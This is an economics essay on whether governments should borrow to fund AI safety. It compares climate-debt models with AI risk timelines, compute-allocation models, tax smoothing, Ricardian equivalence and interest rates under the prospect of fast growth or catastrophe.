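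With transfers, everybody gains. This supports Broome and Foley's central claim that debt can move costs to later people even when the whole world borrows from itself. If damage is modeled as in DICE, the payments look manageable.

With six-fold damage, making everybody better off looks much less practical. People born 200 years after the start pay a tax worth half of their lifetime consumption. They are still 4.69% better off than they would have been without climate policy, in which case damage would have taken almost 30% of GDP. But they would be 45% better off if earlier generations had introduced the carbon tax without charging them for it. It is hard to imagine voters accepting such a tax just because their ancestors agreed to it on their behalf.

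The rise in interest rates is the crowding out that Broome and Foley describe. It also limits the bargain, because the agency has to pay the higher rate on its own debt. Kotlikoff and colleagues say this restricts how large the carbon tax can be today. With six-fold damage, the best starting tax was $80 if all the gains went to people not yet born, and $60 if they all went to people already alive. Giving the gains to people already alive requires more debt, and Kotlikoff and colleagues attribute the lower tax to that debt's effect on interest rates.

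This is nearly the opposite of the result in the extended DICE models, where borrowing led the planner to cut emissions faster. When the lenders are part of the modeled economy, debt can still spread the burden more evenly, but it no longer seems to make extra abatement worthwhile. In practice, debt could lead to more abatement if people who would lose from a carbon tax would otherwise block the tax.

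### Why separate cohorts matter

In DICE, a loss in 2040 and a gain in 2140 happen to the same household. If the gain is large enough, the household is better off and nobody needs compensation. In reality, the person who loses in 2040 will be dead by 2140. A model with separate cohorts can show this person's loss and how large a payment would make up for it.

Kotlikoff and colleagues compared the two approaches by replacing their cohorts with a single household and leaving everything else the same. With damage as in DICE and the standard rate of time preference, the recommended carbon tax was the same in both versions, at $30 a ton and rising by 1.5% a year. That tax left young people worse off in the version with cohorts, but the single-household version gave no reason to compensate anybody. With six-fold damage, the recommended taxes also differed, and the one in the single-household version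 started at $90 a ton and rose by 3% a year.

Kotlikoff and his co-authors defend the assumption that people are selfish in a VoxEU column. They argue that if people cared about their descendants as much as the single household does, voters would have demanded serious climate policy long ago. That doesn't follow, because parents can love their children and still hope that other families will pay for climate policy. The 2019 paper argues in reply that families intermarry, so everyone would end up caring about everyone else's descendants. That may be true in a model, but it is weak evidence about voters.

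Real people are probably somewhere between the two extremes. The cohort model is still the better test because it shows the results for each group separately, so readers can decide how much the groups care about each other. Its main weakness is that its transfers require taxes set by year of birth for centuries ahead. No government does this, and ordinary taxes would lose some of the gain by discouraging work and saving. The model also leaves out uncertainty, and with only one region it can't show one country losing while another gains.

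### What would AI safety bonds displace?

A government that borrows for AI safety has one advantage over a climate bank. Only a few countries host the leading AI developers, so one of them could pay for a safety programme by selling bonds abroad. A single country can borrow from outsiders in this way, though the world as a whole can't. But foreign savings don't add to the world's supply of AI researchers or advanced chips, at least in the short run. The programme would still take researchers and chips from other work, and the kind of work it displaced would affect repayment.

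How much the borrowing crowds out private investment by raising interest rates depends on the size of the programme. In Kotlikoff and colleagues' main case, a debt of 82% of GDP goes with an interest rate about 1.4 percentage points higher. By rough proportional scaling, a $100 billion loan in a $30 trillion economy would raise rates by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost nobody would cancel a project because of that. But Jones's main estimate is that safety is worth 15.8% of GDP a year. Borrowing that much for five years would create a debt of about 79% of GDP even before interest, and crowding out would be serious.

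If Broome and Foley are right that borrowing displaces the investments with the lowest returns first, the bonds would mainly reduce investment in things like housing and ordinary factories. Companies that expect AI data centres to be very profitable would keep building them. Later people would have somewhat fewer houses and factories, but the AI growth meant to repay the debt would continue, which would suit the borrower.

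Suppose $100 billion of safety spending displaces housing and factories that would have earned 5% a year. With returns reinvested, the loss after ten years is $163 billion, or roughly $480 per American. At the $10 million value of a life that Jones starts from, lowering everyone's risk of death by 0.005 percentage points would make up for that loss. This is a small reduction, though it is uncertain whether the programme would achieve it.

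Safety spending can displace other investment by competing for resources as well as by raising interest rates. A safety programme needs chips, electricity and people who understand frontier models, which AI companies also need to build more capable systems. The supply of all three can't grow much within a year or two, so the government would have to outbid the companies. Each chip it bought for safety research would leave one fewer for a commercial data centre, however profitable that data centre would have been. The same $100 billion would then displace investments with much higher returns. At a 15% annual return, the loss after ten years would be $405 billion.

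Slower growth could also make the debt harder to repay. Suppose the economy would have grown by 10% a year for ten years, but displacing data centres cuts this to 9.9%. GDP in the tenth year is then about $700 billion lower. A government that collects a fifth of GDP in taxes would lose about $140 billion of revenue in that year alone, almost as much as the $148 billion it would owe on a ten-year loan at 4%. Nobody knows whether a programme of this size would slow growth by 0.1 percentage points, but even a slowdown that small would be enough to matter.

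For climate bonds, displacing the dirtiest investment is purely an advantage, because cancelling a coal plant also lowers emissions. Cancelling an AI data centre may likewise reduce danger, if it gives researchers more time to make the next systems safe. But data centres, unlike coal plants, are expected to produce the growth that repays the loan. A government could protect that growth by spending on things that AI companies don't compete for, such as new power stations or training for new researchers. These take years to produce results, so this would work only if the danger was still some way off.

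## Do the conditions behind the climate result hold for AI safety?

The financing result depends on four features of DICE, and AI safety differs on all of them. In DICE, the benefits of abatement come decades after the costs, damage builds up gradually, the planner knows what a dollar of abatement achieves, and the economy grows for reasons unrelated to emissions.

| Condition | Climate change in DICE | AI safety | Consequence for a loan |
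|---|---|---|---|
| Time from cost to benefit | About 70 years on average | Roughly 1 to 15 years | Most payers live to see the benefit |
| Kind of harm | Gradual damage | Possibly a single irreversible loss | Only people who escape the loss can repay |
| Effect of spending | Fairly predictable | Very uncertain | It is hard to know how much to borrow |
| Source of growth | Assumed from outside | The technology that creates the risk | Safety measures may delay the income that repays the debt |

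Borrowing can still make sense with the shorter lag, since a planner can gain from cheap credit over ten years as well as over sixty. The shorter lag mainly changes who the loan is between.

### Most payers would live to see the benefit

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI will become powerful enough to be both very dangerous and very productive. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, are at the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they say they think AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

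The most important evidence from Lifland and colleagues is an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several trends, and most of these suggest the superhuman researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because several of the methods use data about the same company. Three months earlier, the chance of progress this fast was less than 4% in even the most aggressive version of the group's model.

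Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with roughly the same chips and data. If it can, ten years of progress might fit into six months. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the podcast's host forecasts superintelligence by 2030.

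These forecasts can change a lot in a short time, so a government shouldn't base a loan's repayment date on one person's median. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by the end of that year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

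Counting from the end of 2026, the forecasts imply a lag of about one year at the shortest and 14 years at Erdil's median of 2040. One to fifteen years is a reasonable working range, although Erdil gives about even odds of a longer wait.

The lag could be even shorter for safety work done just before the dangerous period. Gan's model follows a lab for 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts. Three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of that rise in capability. Because progress speeds up, the lab doesn't reach the halfway point until month 15 by Gan's formula for arrival dates, so most of the danger falls in the last three months. Weighting each month by its share of the danger gives an average lag of about 16 months for safety work done on the first day. Fries and Quante's figure of 70 years for abatement is the same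 kind of average.

The extra output would take longer to arrive, because companies need time to reorganise around new technology. Even so, most of today's taxpayers would probably be alive for much of it. In the 55-cohort model from the previous section, 54 of today's cohorts are alive after one year, 40 after 15 years and none after 70.

With a lag this short, debt is mostly a transfer between people alive now. The important differences are between people who own shares in AI companies and people who lose their jobs to AI, between a developer that slows down and a rival that doesn't, and between countries that host the new industries and those that don't. All of these can be hidden in a cohort model, which groups people by birth year, because two people born in 1990 may be on opposite sides. Age still matters for the oldest taxpayers, who could pay for safety today and die before the economy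 gets much richer.

### If the benefits take much longer

If Erdil's median is too early and the large gains arrive in 2080, most people who paid for safety in the 2020s would be dead by then. The climate argument for moving part of the cost to later cohorts would apply again, with the same limits.

But a long wait weakens the reason to borrow soon. A government with fifty years to prepare can pay for a steady research programme out of taxes and wait to see which methods work. Early research might also go out of date. In one of Gan's scenarios, safety knowledge from the start of the 18 months loses half its protective value by the end. With the same amount of safety work, the chance of catastrophe is then 77%, compared with 58% when knowledge keeps its value. Over fifty years of new AI designs, old research could lose even more of its value.

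Safety policy can delay the growth that would repay the loan. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) roughly estimates that moving computing power away from capability research from January 2027, under a scheme with a 15% cap, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. A government that slowed AI in these ways would need a loan that fell due only after the growth arrived.

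Even with a short lag, a government can charge people who aren't born yet by refinancing the debt until they pay taxes. They would benefit from a catastrophe avoided in 2028 as much as anyone. The short lag only removes the argument for passing on the cost because today's taxpayers will never see the benefit.

### One irreversible loss

In DICE, climate damage takes a share of output every year. If people cut emissions too little, their grandchildren earn less but still work, pay taxes and repay loans. Those grandchildren can also respond by cutting emissions faster. Fries and Quante measure burden as cost per GDP, which makes sense because every generation has both climate costs and an income to pay them with.

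Gan models an AI catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, there is no damage to pay for, and if it does, people may have no income for a government to tax. A loan can't spread the burden across these two outcomes, because money from the good one can't reach anybody in the bad one.

Another problem is that the people who repay the loan might have survived without the safety work, and nobody could tell afterwards whether they would have. In Gan's main scenario, safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The chance of survival rises from 25% to 49%, so people would have survived anyway in about half of the outcomes in which they survive to repay. If the risk starts at 25% and falls to 14%, that share rises to 87%.

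The spending still benefits everyone by improving their chance of survival, just as fire insurance is worth having even if the house never burns down. But taxpayers would get the bill after they knew that no disaster had happened, and some would say that the danger had never been real. Climate damage leaves more evidence, because people can see floods and measure temperatures even after a successful policy.

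Climate change and AI overlap in the kinds of harm they can do. Fries and Quante mention versions of DICE that include tipping points and catastrophic risks, although the financing result comes from a version with gradual damage. AI can also do gradual damage, for example through fraud and cyberattacks. A loan to reduce this harm would be much closer to the climate case, because people would have losses to avoid and would still have incomes to repay it from.

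### How much safety does the money buy?

Climate policy has large uncertainties, but a power company that replaces a coal plant with wind turbines can count the tons of carbon it no longer emits. AI safety has no comparable unit. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026). The hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

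Gan derived the effect of safety research from a single judgment that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. This implies that a month of research at the lab's usual level of safety work lowers all later danger by about 8%, so the danger halves every eight months. Gan calls the use of the 40% figure a modelling choice and acknowledges that it makes safety research productive.

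Changing this number has a large effect. Gan also varied the productivity of safety research while keeping the underlying danger the same. In each case, the lab permanently raises safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 14.5%.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the usual 5% | Chance with 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the main assumption | 97.9% | 96.8% |
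| Main assumption | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| One and a half times the main assumption | 51.1% | 30.7% |

The same sacrifice lowers the risk by about one percentage point in the first row and by 20 points in the last. Lenders and taxpayers need to be able to tell these cases apart to judge whether the loan is worth its cost.

Uncertainty matters less for deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computing power. In the ten scenarios where safety work doesn't make AI more capable, Gan found that a split chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split tested. The gap reached 5.9 points when safety work did improve capability, because that changed how much safety work could be done. A government could therefore have a good idea of how to divide the chips without knowing how much to borrow.

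### Growth and danger from the same research

Growth in DICE comes mostly from productivity gains that are an input to the model. Climate damage slows growth a little, but no amount of abatement stops technology from improving, so the taxpayers who repay a climate loan are richer for reasons largely unrelated to the loan.

The AI research that would make taxpayers richer also creates the danger. A safety measure that slows this research delays the income meant to repay the loan. In Gan's scenario, a lab that halves its capability research finishes about four months late. The delay would be 7.5 months if its stock of chips weren't growing.

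Taking the computing power from customers avoids this delay, but growth might still slow a little if those customers are businesses that use AI to do research or build things. Gan's model doesn't include the wider economy, so it can't show how large this effect would be.

### Customers or capability research?

Gan starts from a lab that uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Computing power for more safety research has to come from capability research or customers. The regulator in the model wants to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible without taking too much computing power from customers or delaying any level of capability by more than 12 months.

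In the main case, customers may lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months. This lets the lab take away about 22% of their computing power, because Gan assumes customers give up their least valuable uses first. Capability research keeps its 50% in all of these plans, and customers lose the same amount of value overall from each change.

| Plan | Safety share | Customer share | Chance of catastrophe |
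|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase in safety | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Large increase early, then back to normal | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Gradual reduction in twelve steps | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | Low at first, then 45% | 51% |

The best plans do most of the extra safety work early. Knowledge gained in the first month protects people for the whole dangerous period, but by the last month there is hardly any danger left to reduce. Taking computing power from customers early also deprives them of less value, because the models are weaker and there are fewer chips. Doing the work early would be less attractive if safety research became much more productive as models improved.

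If the probability of catastrophe starts at 25% instead of 75%, the twelve-step plan lowers it to 14%; if it starts at 10%, the plan lowers it to about 5%. These figures are scenario inputs and their results, not estimates of the real danger. Gan assumed the 50/5/45 split and took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The main case also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts. If the danger instead continues at full strength, the chance of catastrophe is above 99% with or without a constant increase in safety work.

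Whether the computing power for safety should come from customers depends on what happens at the end of the 18 months. Suppose the lab has already moved to the constant plan and wants to give safety one more percentage point of its computing power. If the point comes from customers, they lose some service now. If it comes from capability research, they lose nothing now, but they wait longer for better models, and the lab finishes about three days later. The delay also gives safety researchers more time. Per point moved, taking computing power from capability research removes 25% more danger than taking it from customers.

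The amount of service lost by waiting three days depends on how much customers gain at the finish, when capability research no longer needs its half of the chips. If customers can use all of the freed chips, their share jumps to 95%. Delay then loses a lot of service, and taking computing power from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research. If the freed chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share only returns to 45%, and capability research is the better source by about the same margin. The two sources are equally good when the customer share after the finish is 63.5%, which Gan calls the funding threshold.

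This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the lab's computing power, taking some of that power causes so little delay that research is the better source no matter how many chips customers can use. Real labs may be above 64%. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64%. The threshold also changes a lot if customers lose more or less value from each cut than Gan assumes.

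Larsen and Dean would take computing power from capability research and give most of it to customers. In their illustration, capability research's share of computing power falls from 64% to 19%, the customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research outside capabilities, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Customers would need no compensation under this plan, but the lab's shareholders might need some, and the government would have to wait longer for growth.

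### Paying people to give up chips

Debt could help with either source. Gan's model contains no prices, but a government could borrow to compensate customers. Suppose customers would have valued their services over the 18 months at $100 billion. A loss of 11.5% is then worth $11.5 billion to them. If the government borrows that amount at 4% for ten years and pays it to customers, they have less reason to oppose the safety measure, and later taxpayers owe $17 billion.

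Customers can't use the compensation to buy back what they lost, though. If they all spend it on AI services, they bid up the price of the remaining computing power. They have to accept something else, such as cheaper electricity or new offices. A lab compensated for slower research has the same problem if it tries to buy more chips.

Larger payments could persuade customers to give up more of their services, but each further cut would lower the risk by less. If customers give up 11.5% of their services, the best plan Gan found that doesn't cut research lowers the risk from 75% to 51%. Giving up 34.5% lowers it to 36%, and giving up 69.1% lowers it to 30%.

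A lab can't borrow chips from its future stock, so in practice it has to take chips for safety from people who want to use them today. Computing power in Gan's scenario doubles every six months, so the lab has eight times as much after 18 months as it did at the start. The best plan uses more than a third of the chips for safety in the first few months, when the lab has the fewest. A third of the starting stock is only about 4% of the stock after 18 months, so if the lab could borrow those chips, repaying them then would take only a small share of what it had.

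Customers could in effect lend computing power by accepting less now in return for more later, and Gan's regulator counts extra services later against earlier losses. But the chips still come from the stock that exists now, and repaying customers later takes chips from some other use.

Money can eventually increase the supply of chips, but Gan treats the stock as fixed because labs commit to buying most of their computing power years in advance. New factories wouldn't help much if the dangerous period began in 2027.

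Safety research needs skilled people too. In Gan's model, half of the lab's normal progress on safety requires no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns. Almost tripling the safety share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%. More researchers might raise that number, but training them takes years. Computing power may partly replace them as AI improves. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that more computing power increasingly means more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. That would ease the shortage of people, but it would also make today's chips even more valuable.

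Time may be the hardest constraint. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the work. A loan can compensate people who lose income during a slowdown, which might make a longer slowdown politically possible. If the wait is closer to fifteen years, the loan could also pay for new chip factories and for training today's school students as researchers.

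## If the same people pay and gain, is there still a reason to borrow?

Most of today's taxpayers would probably live to benefit from AI safety spending, because the dangerous period may be only years away. If they gain more than they pay, a government can justify the spending without counting the benefits to later generations. It then needs another reason to borrow, such as making taxes less harmful or the programme easier to accept.

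### What safety is worth to people alive now

Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over two decades, that comes to $5,000 a year, or between 5% and 6% of US GDP per head. Jones concludes that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, he notes that the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

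In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also argue that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on longtermism. They think a democratic government can't use the longtermist argument because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

The $100,000 is a ceiling, since it assumes that money removes the whole risk. Jones's formal model drops this assumption. It has a single chance of catastrophe at the end of a period, which lasts ten years in the main case. Spending lowers the risk with diminishing returns:

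risk = δ₀ × (1 − φ) + δ₀ × φ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending (1%), φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove (half), x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α is how well spending works. In the main case, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

The model recommends spending nothing when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5), and T is the length of the period in years (10). WTP is what people would pay to eliminate all of the removable risk, which Jones puts at 60% of one year's GDP. The product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the spending worked a fifth as well, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero.

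Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each assumption at random from a range in which every value was equally likely. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. He repeated the exercise with some concern for one future generation, and again with risks of up to 10%.

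| | Main simulations | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, share of GDP per year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Simulations where the best amount is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Simulations where it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

### Ten years of spending

These figures look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the main case, people would pay 60% of one year's GDP to remove all the removable risk. The model's recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP in total, to remove two thirds of that risk. That is about four times what the reduction is worth to them.

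The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the full value of the lives saved, but appears to charge people for only one of the ten years of spending. This is an inference from the equations in the March 2025 version of the paper, and Jones might disagree.

Charging for all ten years removes T from the rule, so spending is worthwhile only if ξ × WTP is greater than 1. In the main case this product is 0.3, so the best amount to spend is zero. In a rough recalculation with the changed rule, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of the main simulations, instead of 67%. With risks of up to 10%, the share is about half.

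The argument for spending on safety can still hold in this case, but it depends much more on the size of the risk and on what the money achieves. The $100 billion programme from the earlier illustration costs about $300 per American. If a life is valued at $10 million, the programme must lower everyone's risk of death by at least 0.003 percentage points to be worth its cost.

| Assumption about the $100 billion programme | Fall in risk (percentage points) | Value per American |
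|---|---|---|
| Jones's main assumptions, with a 1% risk | 0.001 | $120 |
| The same effectiveness, with a 5% risk | 0.006 | $580 |
| It removes a hundredth of a 1% risk | 0.01 | $1,000 |
| It removes a tenth of a 1% risk | 0.1 | $10,000 |

A 5% risk isn't an extreme assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His main assumption about effectiveness may be pessimistic for a first programme, because current spending is so low that some of the best projects may still lack money.

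In the simulations, however, safety spending cannot increase the risk. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* noted that many people who work on AI risk accuse each other of making it worse. Safety spending is also hard to define. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, notes that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how AI develops, whereas Jones's model treats safety as a separate purchase.

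If the programme passes this test, Americans alive now gain from it even if they pay the whole bill. They could pay through taxes this year, so the remaining question is what they would gain by borrowing.

### Spreading a tax over more years

Taxes do harm beyond the money they collect, because people change their behaviour to avoid them. Someone might turn down a weekend job that would have been worth taking without the tax. According to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), this harm tends to be proportional to the square of the tax rate, so doubling the rate roughly quadruples it.

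Barro (1979) concluded in *On the Determination of the Public Debt* that a government that wants its taxes to do as little harm as possible should plan for a constant tax rate and borrow when its spending is temporarily high, as in a war. Economists call this tax smoothing.

Suppose a country with a 25% tax decides to spend 5% of GDP a year on AI safety for two years. It can raise the tax to 30% for those two years, or borrow and raise it to 25.5% for twenty years. For simplicity, the interest rate is zero and the economy doesn't grow.

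| | Tax rate | Extra harm per year | Total extra harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay as you go | 30% for two years | 30² − 25² = 275 | 550 |
| Borrow | 25.5% for twenty years | 25.5² − 25² = 25.25 | 505 |

Borrowing reduces the harm from 550 units to 505, or by about 8%. It can't reduce it much further, because 500 of the units come from raising a tax that is already 25%, however the increase is spread over time. Spreading it out reduces only the other 50 units, to 5.

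If each percentage point of tax shrinks the taxed activity by 0.5%, the 45 units are worth about $34 billion in a $30 trillion economy, while the programme costs $3 trillion. For a one-year, $100 billion programme, spreading the tax over twenty years avoids less than 1% of the extra harm. Tax smoothing is therefore a good reason to borrow for a huge, short programme but a very weak one for a small programme.

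Under Barro's formula, the government borrows a smaller share of the extra cost the longer the spending lasts. With a 5% interest rate and 3.5% growth, it borrows 97% of the first year's extra cost for a two-year programme, 93% for a five-year one, about 75% for a twenty-year one and nothing for a permanent one. The shares for temporary programmes are high because Barro's government can spread the tax over the whole future. He acknowledges that a large enough debt would make lenders worry about default.

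Governments have often paid for wars roughly this way. *The Ricardian Approach to Budget Deficits* (Barro, 1988) reports that British deficits rose about one-for-one with temporary military spending between the early 1700s and 1918. The US borrowed less than the theory recommends and raised tax rates in wartime.

Barro's model gives another reason to delay taxes if income will grow faster than government spending, because the same tax rate will then raise more revenue later. AI might cause such growth. But this reason depends on the interest rate, and it would also apply to borrowing for schools and roads.

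### Would people just save for the later tax?

Apart from tax smoothing, Barro thinks it makes little difference whether a government taxes or borrows. Suppose the government postpones a $1,000 tax for ten years and borrows at 4%, so the later tax is $1,480. A taxpayer who expects this can put the $1,000 in a savings account at 4% and have $1,480 when the bill arrives. If taxpayers do this, spending, interest rates and investment stay the same. *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?* (Barro, 1974) similarly argues that government bonds make people richer as a group only if the bonds are worth more than the future taxes needed to repay them.

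This question is about Ricardian equivalence, which came up earlier with climate debt. One objection is that taxpayers may die before they have to repay the debt. Barro calculates that this has little effect on spending, even for people with no children to save for. If the government borrows an extra dollar at 3% interest, someone with thirty years to live spends only 2.1 cents more per year. The effect is even smaller for an AI safety loan due within ten years.

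People also don't know how much of the later tax they will pay. This could be a large problem with AI, because a programmer who expects to lose her job may expect to pay very little. Barro argues that uncertainty could raise or lower saving. If people can't tell who will have to pay, they may save more as a precaution. But an income tax also works like insurance, since people whose incomes fall pay less, which gives them a reason to save less.

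The most damaging objection is that people hardly think about future taxes. *Ricardian Non-Equivalence* (Eichenbaum, Guerreiro and Obradović, 2025) reports a survey of 6,000 people in the US, which found that most ignored the future taxes behind a government payment when they planned their spending. *How Ricardian Are We?* (Adams and Matthes, 2026) uses decades of economic data to estimate that US households take account of only about a fifth of their future taxes. It quotes David Ricardo, after whom the theory is named, who wrote in 1820 that taxpayers "never so estimate them".

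Barro's best counterexample is Israel. When the government's saving rate fell from −4% to −11% in 1984, the private saving rate rose from 17% to 26%. Private saving fell again when the government closed the deficit. But this was one episode, during very high inflation, and Barro says it can't settle the question. The recent American evidence is more relevant to a US loan.

If Adams and Matthes are right, borrowing for AI safety would let people consume more now than an immediate tax would. In their model, the extra consumption crowds out substantial investment. The later tax would also surprise many of the people who pay it.

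### Who would gain from paying later?

Some people would be better off with a later tax because they can't borrow as cheaply as the government. A household that covers a $1,000 tax with a loan at 15% owes more than $4,000 after ten years. If the government borrows instead, the household owes $1,480 in tax at that point. Barro describes this as an indirect loan from people with good credit to people without it. The government can make this loan because it can collect taxes from people whom banks wouldn't trust to repay.

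Older people could gain too. Jones assumes that the value of a life falls in proportion to the years remaining, from $10 million with forty years left to $7.5 million with thirty. At that rate, the life of someone with ten years left is worth $2.5 million, and removing a 1% risk is worth $25,000 to them. If a programme that removed this risk charged everybody $30,000 at the start, that person would lose $5,000 overall. If the government borrowed the money and charged everybody $1,500 a year for twenty years, without interest, the same person would pay $15,000 before they died and gain $10,000 overall. Younger people would have to cover the other $15,000, but those with forty years left would gain $100,000 each and could easily afford to.

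A government could help both groups without borrowing by exempting poor households and charging older people less. Debt is useful mainly where these measures are politically impossible or hard to administer.

### Would debt be easier to vote for?

A programme can be worth its cost and still not get funded. In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) compares AI safety with defence against asteroids, which most Americans support. In a 2023 survey, only 9% thought NASA shouldn't do it. Yet by her rough calculation, US spending on it implies a value of only about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. She suggests that voters find it hard to judge very small risks, and that a country has less reason to pay for protection that other countries get free.

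Debt solves neither problem, but it makes the cost less visible. If households notice only a fifth of their future taxes, a $100 billion loan might feel like a $20 billion tax. That could get a good safety programme through a parliament that would otherwise reject it, but it would also help a useless one pass. Whether this is fair to the people who repay the loan is a separate question.

### Taxing AI chips instead

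A government could fund safety research with a tax on AI chips instead of borrowing. Jones lists this tax in slides from August 2025, under the problem of getting AI labs to take account of the risk they impose on everyone else. A loan repaid from general taxes does not address that problem.

A chip tax could also help with the race between labs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each lab keeps racing because slowing down alone would achieve little. A tax raises costs for every lab that buys chips in the country, so none of them falls behind a domestic rival by paying it.

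Korinek and Lockwood are wary of such taxes as a way to raise revenue, because chips are capital and taxing capital discourages investment. While people still consume most of what the economy produces, Korinek and Lockwood would rather tax AI services when consumers buy them, or the unusually high profits of chip makers with little competition. Their objection is weaker if building AI faster is dangerous, because some of the lost investment would then have done more harm than good. But the tax would also slow the growth that would make people richer.

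A chip tax would also make it easier for the government to outbid AI companies for computing power. If the government taxed commercial purchases and exempted safety research, companies would buy fewer chips and leave more for safety researchers.

The main weakness of a chip tax is its limited revenue. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, or $300 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. That investment has probably grown since, but chips are only part of it. Raising $100 billion in one year would take a 33% tax on all $300 billion, even if nobody bought less. To raise 5% of GDP, the tax would have to collect five times as much as companies invest in AI.

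A government could borrow $100 billion now and repay it from a smaller chip tax. A 10% tax on $300 billion of annual AI investment would raise $30 billion a year, enough to repay the loan at 4% interest in just under four years. AI companies, their shareholders and their customers would pay most of the tax. If the tax reduced investment, repayment would take longer, but safety researchers might also have more time.

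## What interest would the debt carry if AI might bring fast growth or catastrophe?

Most of the loans so far carried a real interest rate of 4%, whatever happened to the economy. But a government would borrow for AI safety because it expected AI to bring fast growth, catastrophe or both, and lenders who expected the same would probably want more than 4%. Whether growth makes the debt easier to repay depends on how much more they want.

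### Hope and fear both discourage saving

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead by then also have less reason to save. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied this reasoning to AI, and their June 2026 version reaches the same conclusion. Their argument amounts to adding the hazard to the Ramsey rate:

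r ≈ ρ + ηg + h

A yearly chance of extinction (h) raises the real interest rate in the same way as impatience (ρ). With ρ = 1%, log utility (η = 1) and 2% yearly growth, the rate is 3%. Adding a 2% yearly chance of extinction raises it to 5%. If there is no extinction risk but AI lifts growth to 30% a year, the rate is 31%.

The link with growth has exceptions. If growth becomes less certain as well as faster, people may save more as a precaution, which would lower interest rates. In the version of the formula that allows for this, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in growth lowers the rate by half a percentage point when η = 1 and by two points when η = 2.

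Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can mean either more of the same goods or new kinds of goods. Someone with ten sofas has little use for an eleventh, but might pay almost anything for a new drug that adds thirty years of life. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep extra money valuable however rich people become, in which case growth wouldn't raise interest rates, though extinction risk still would.

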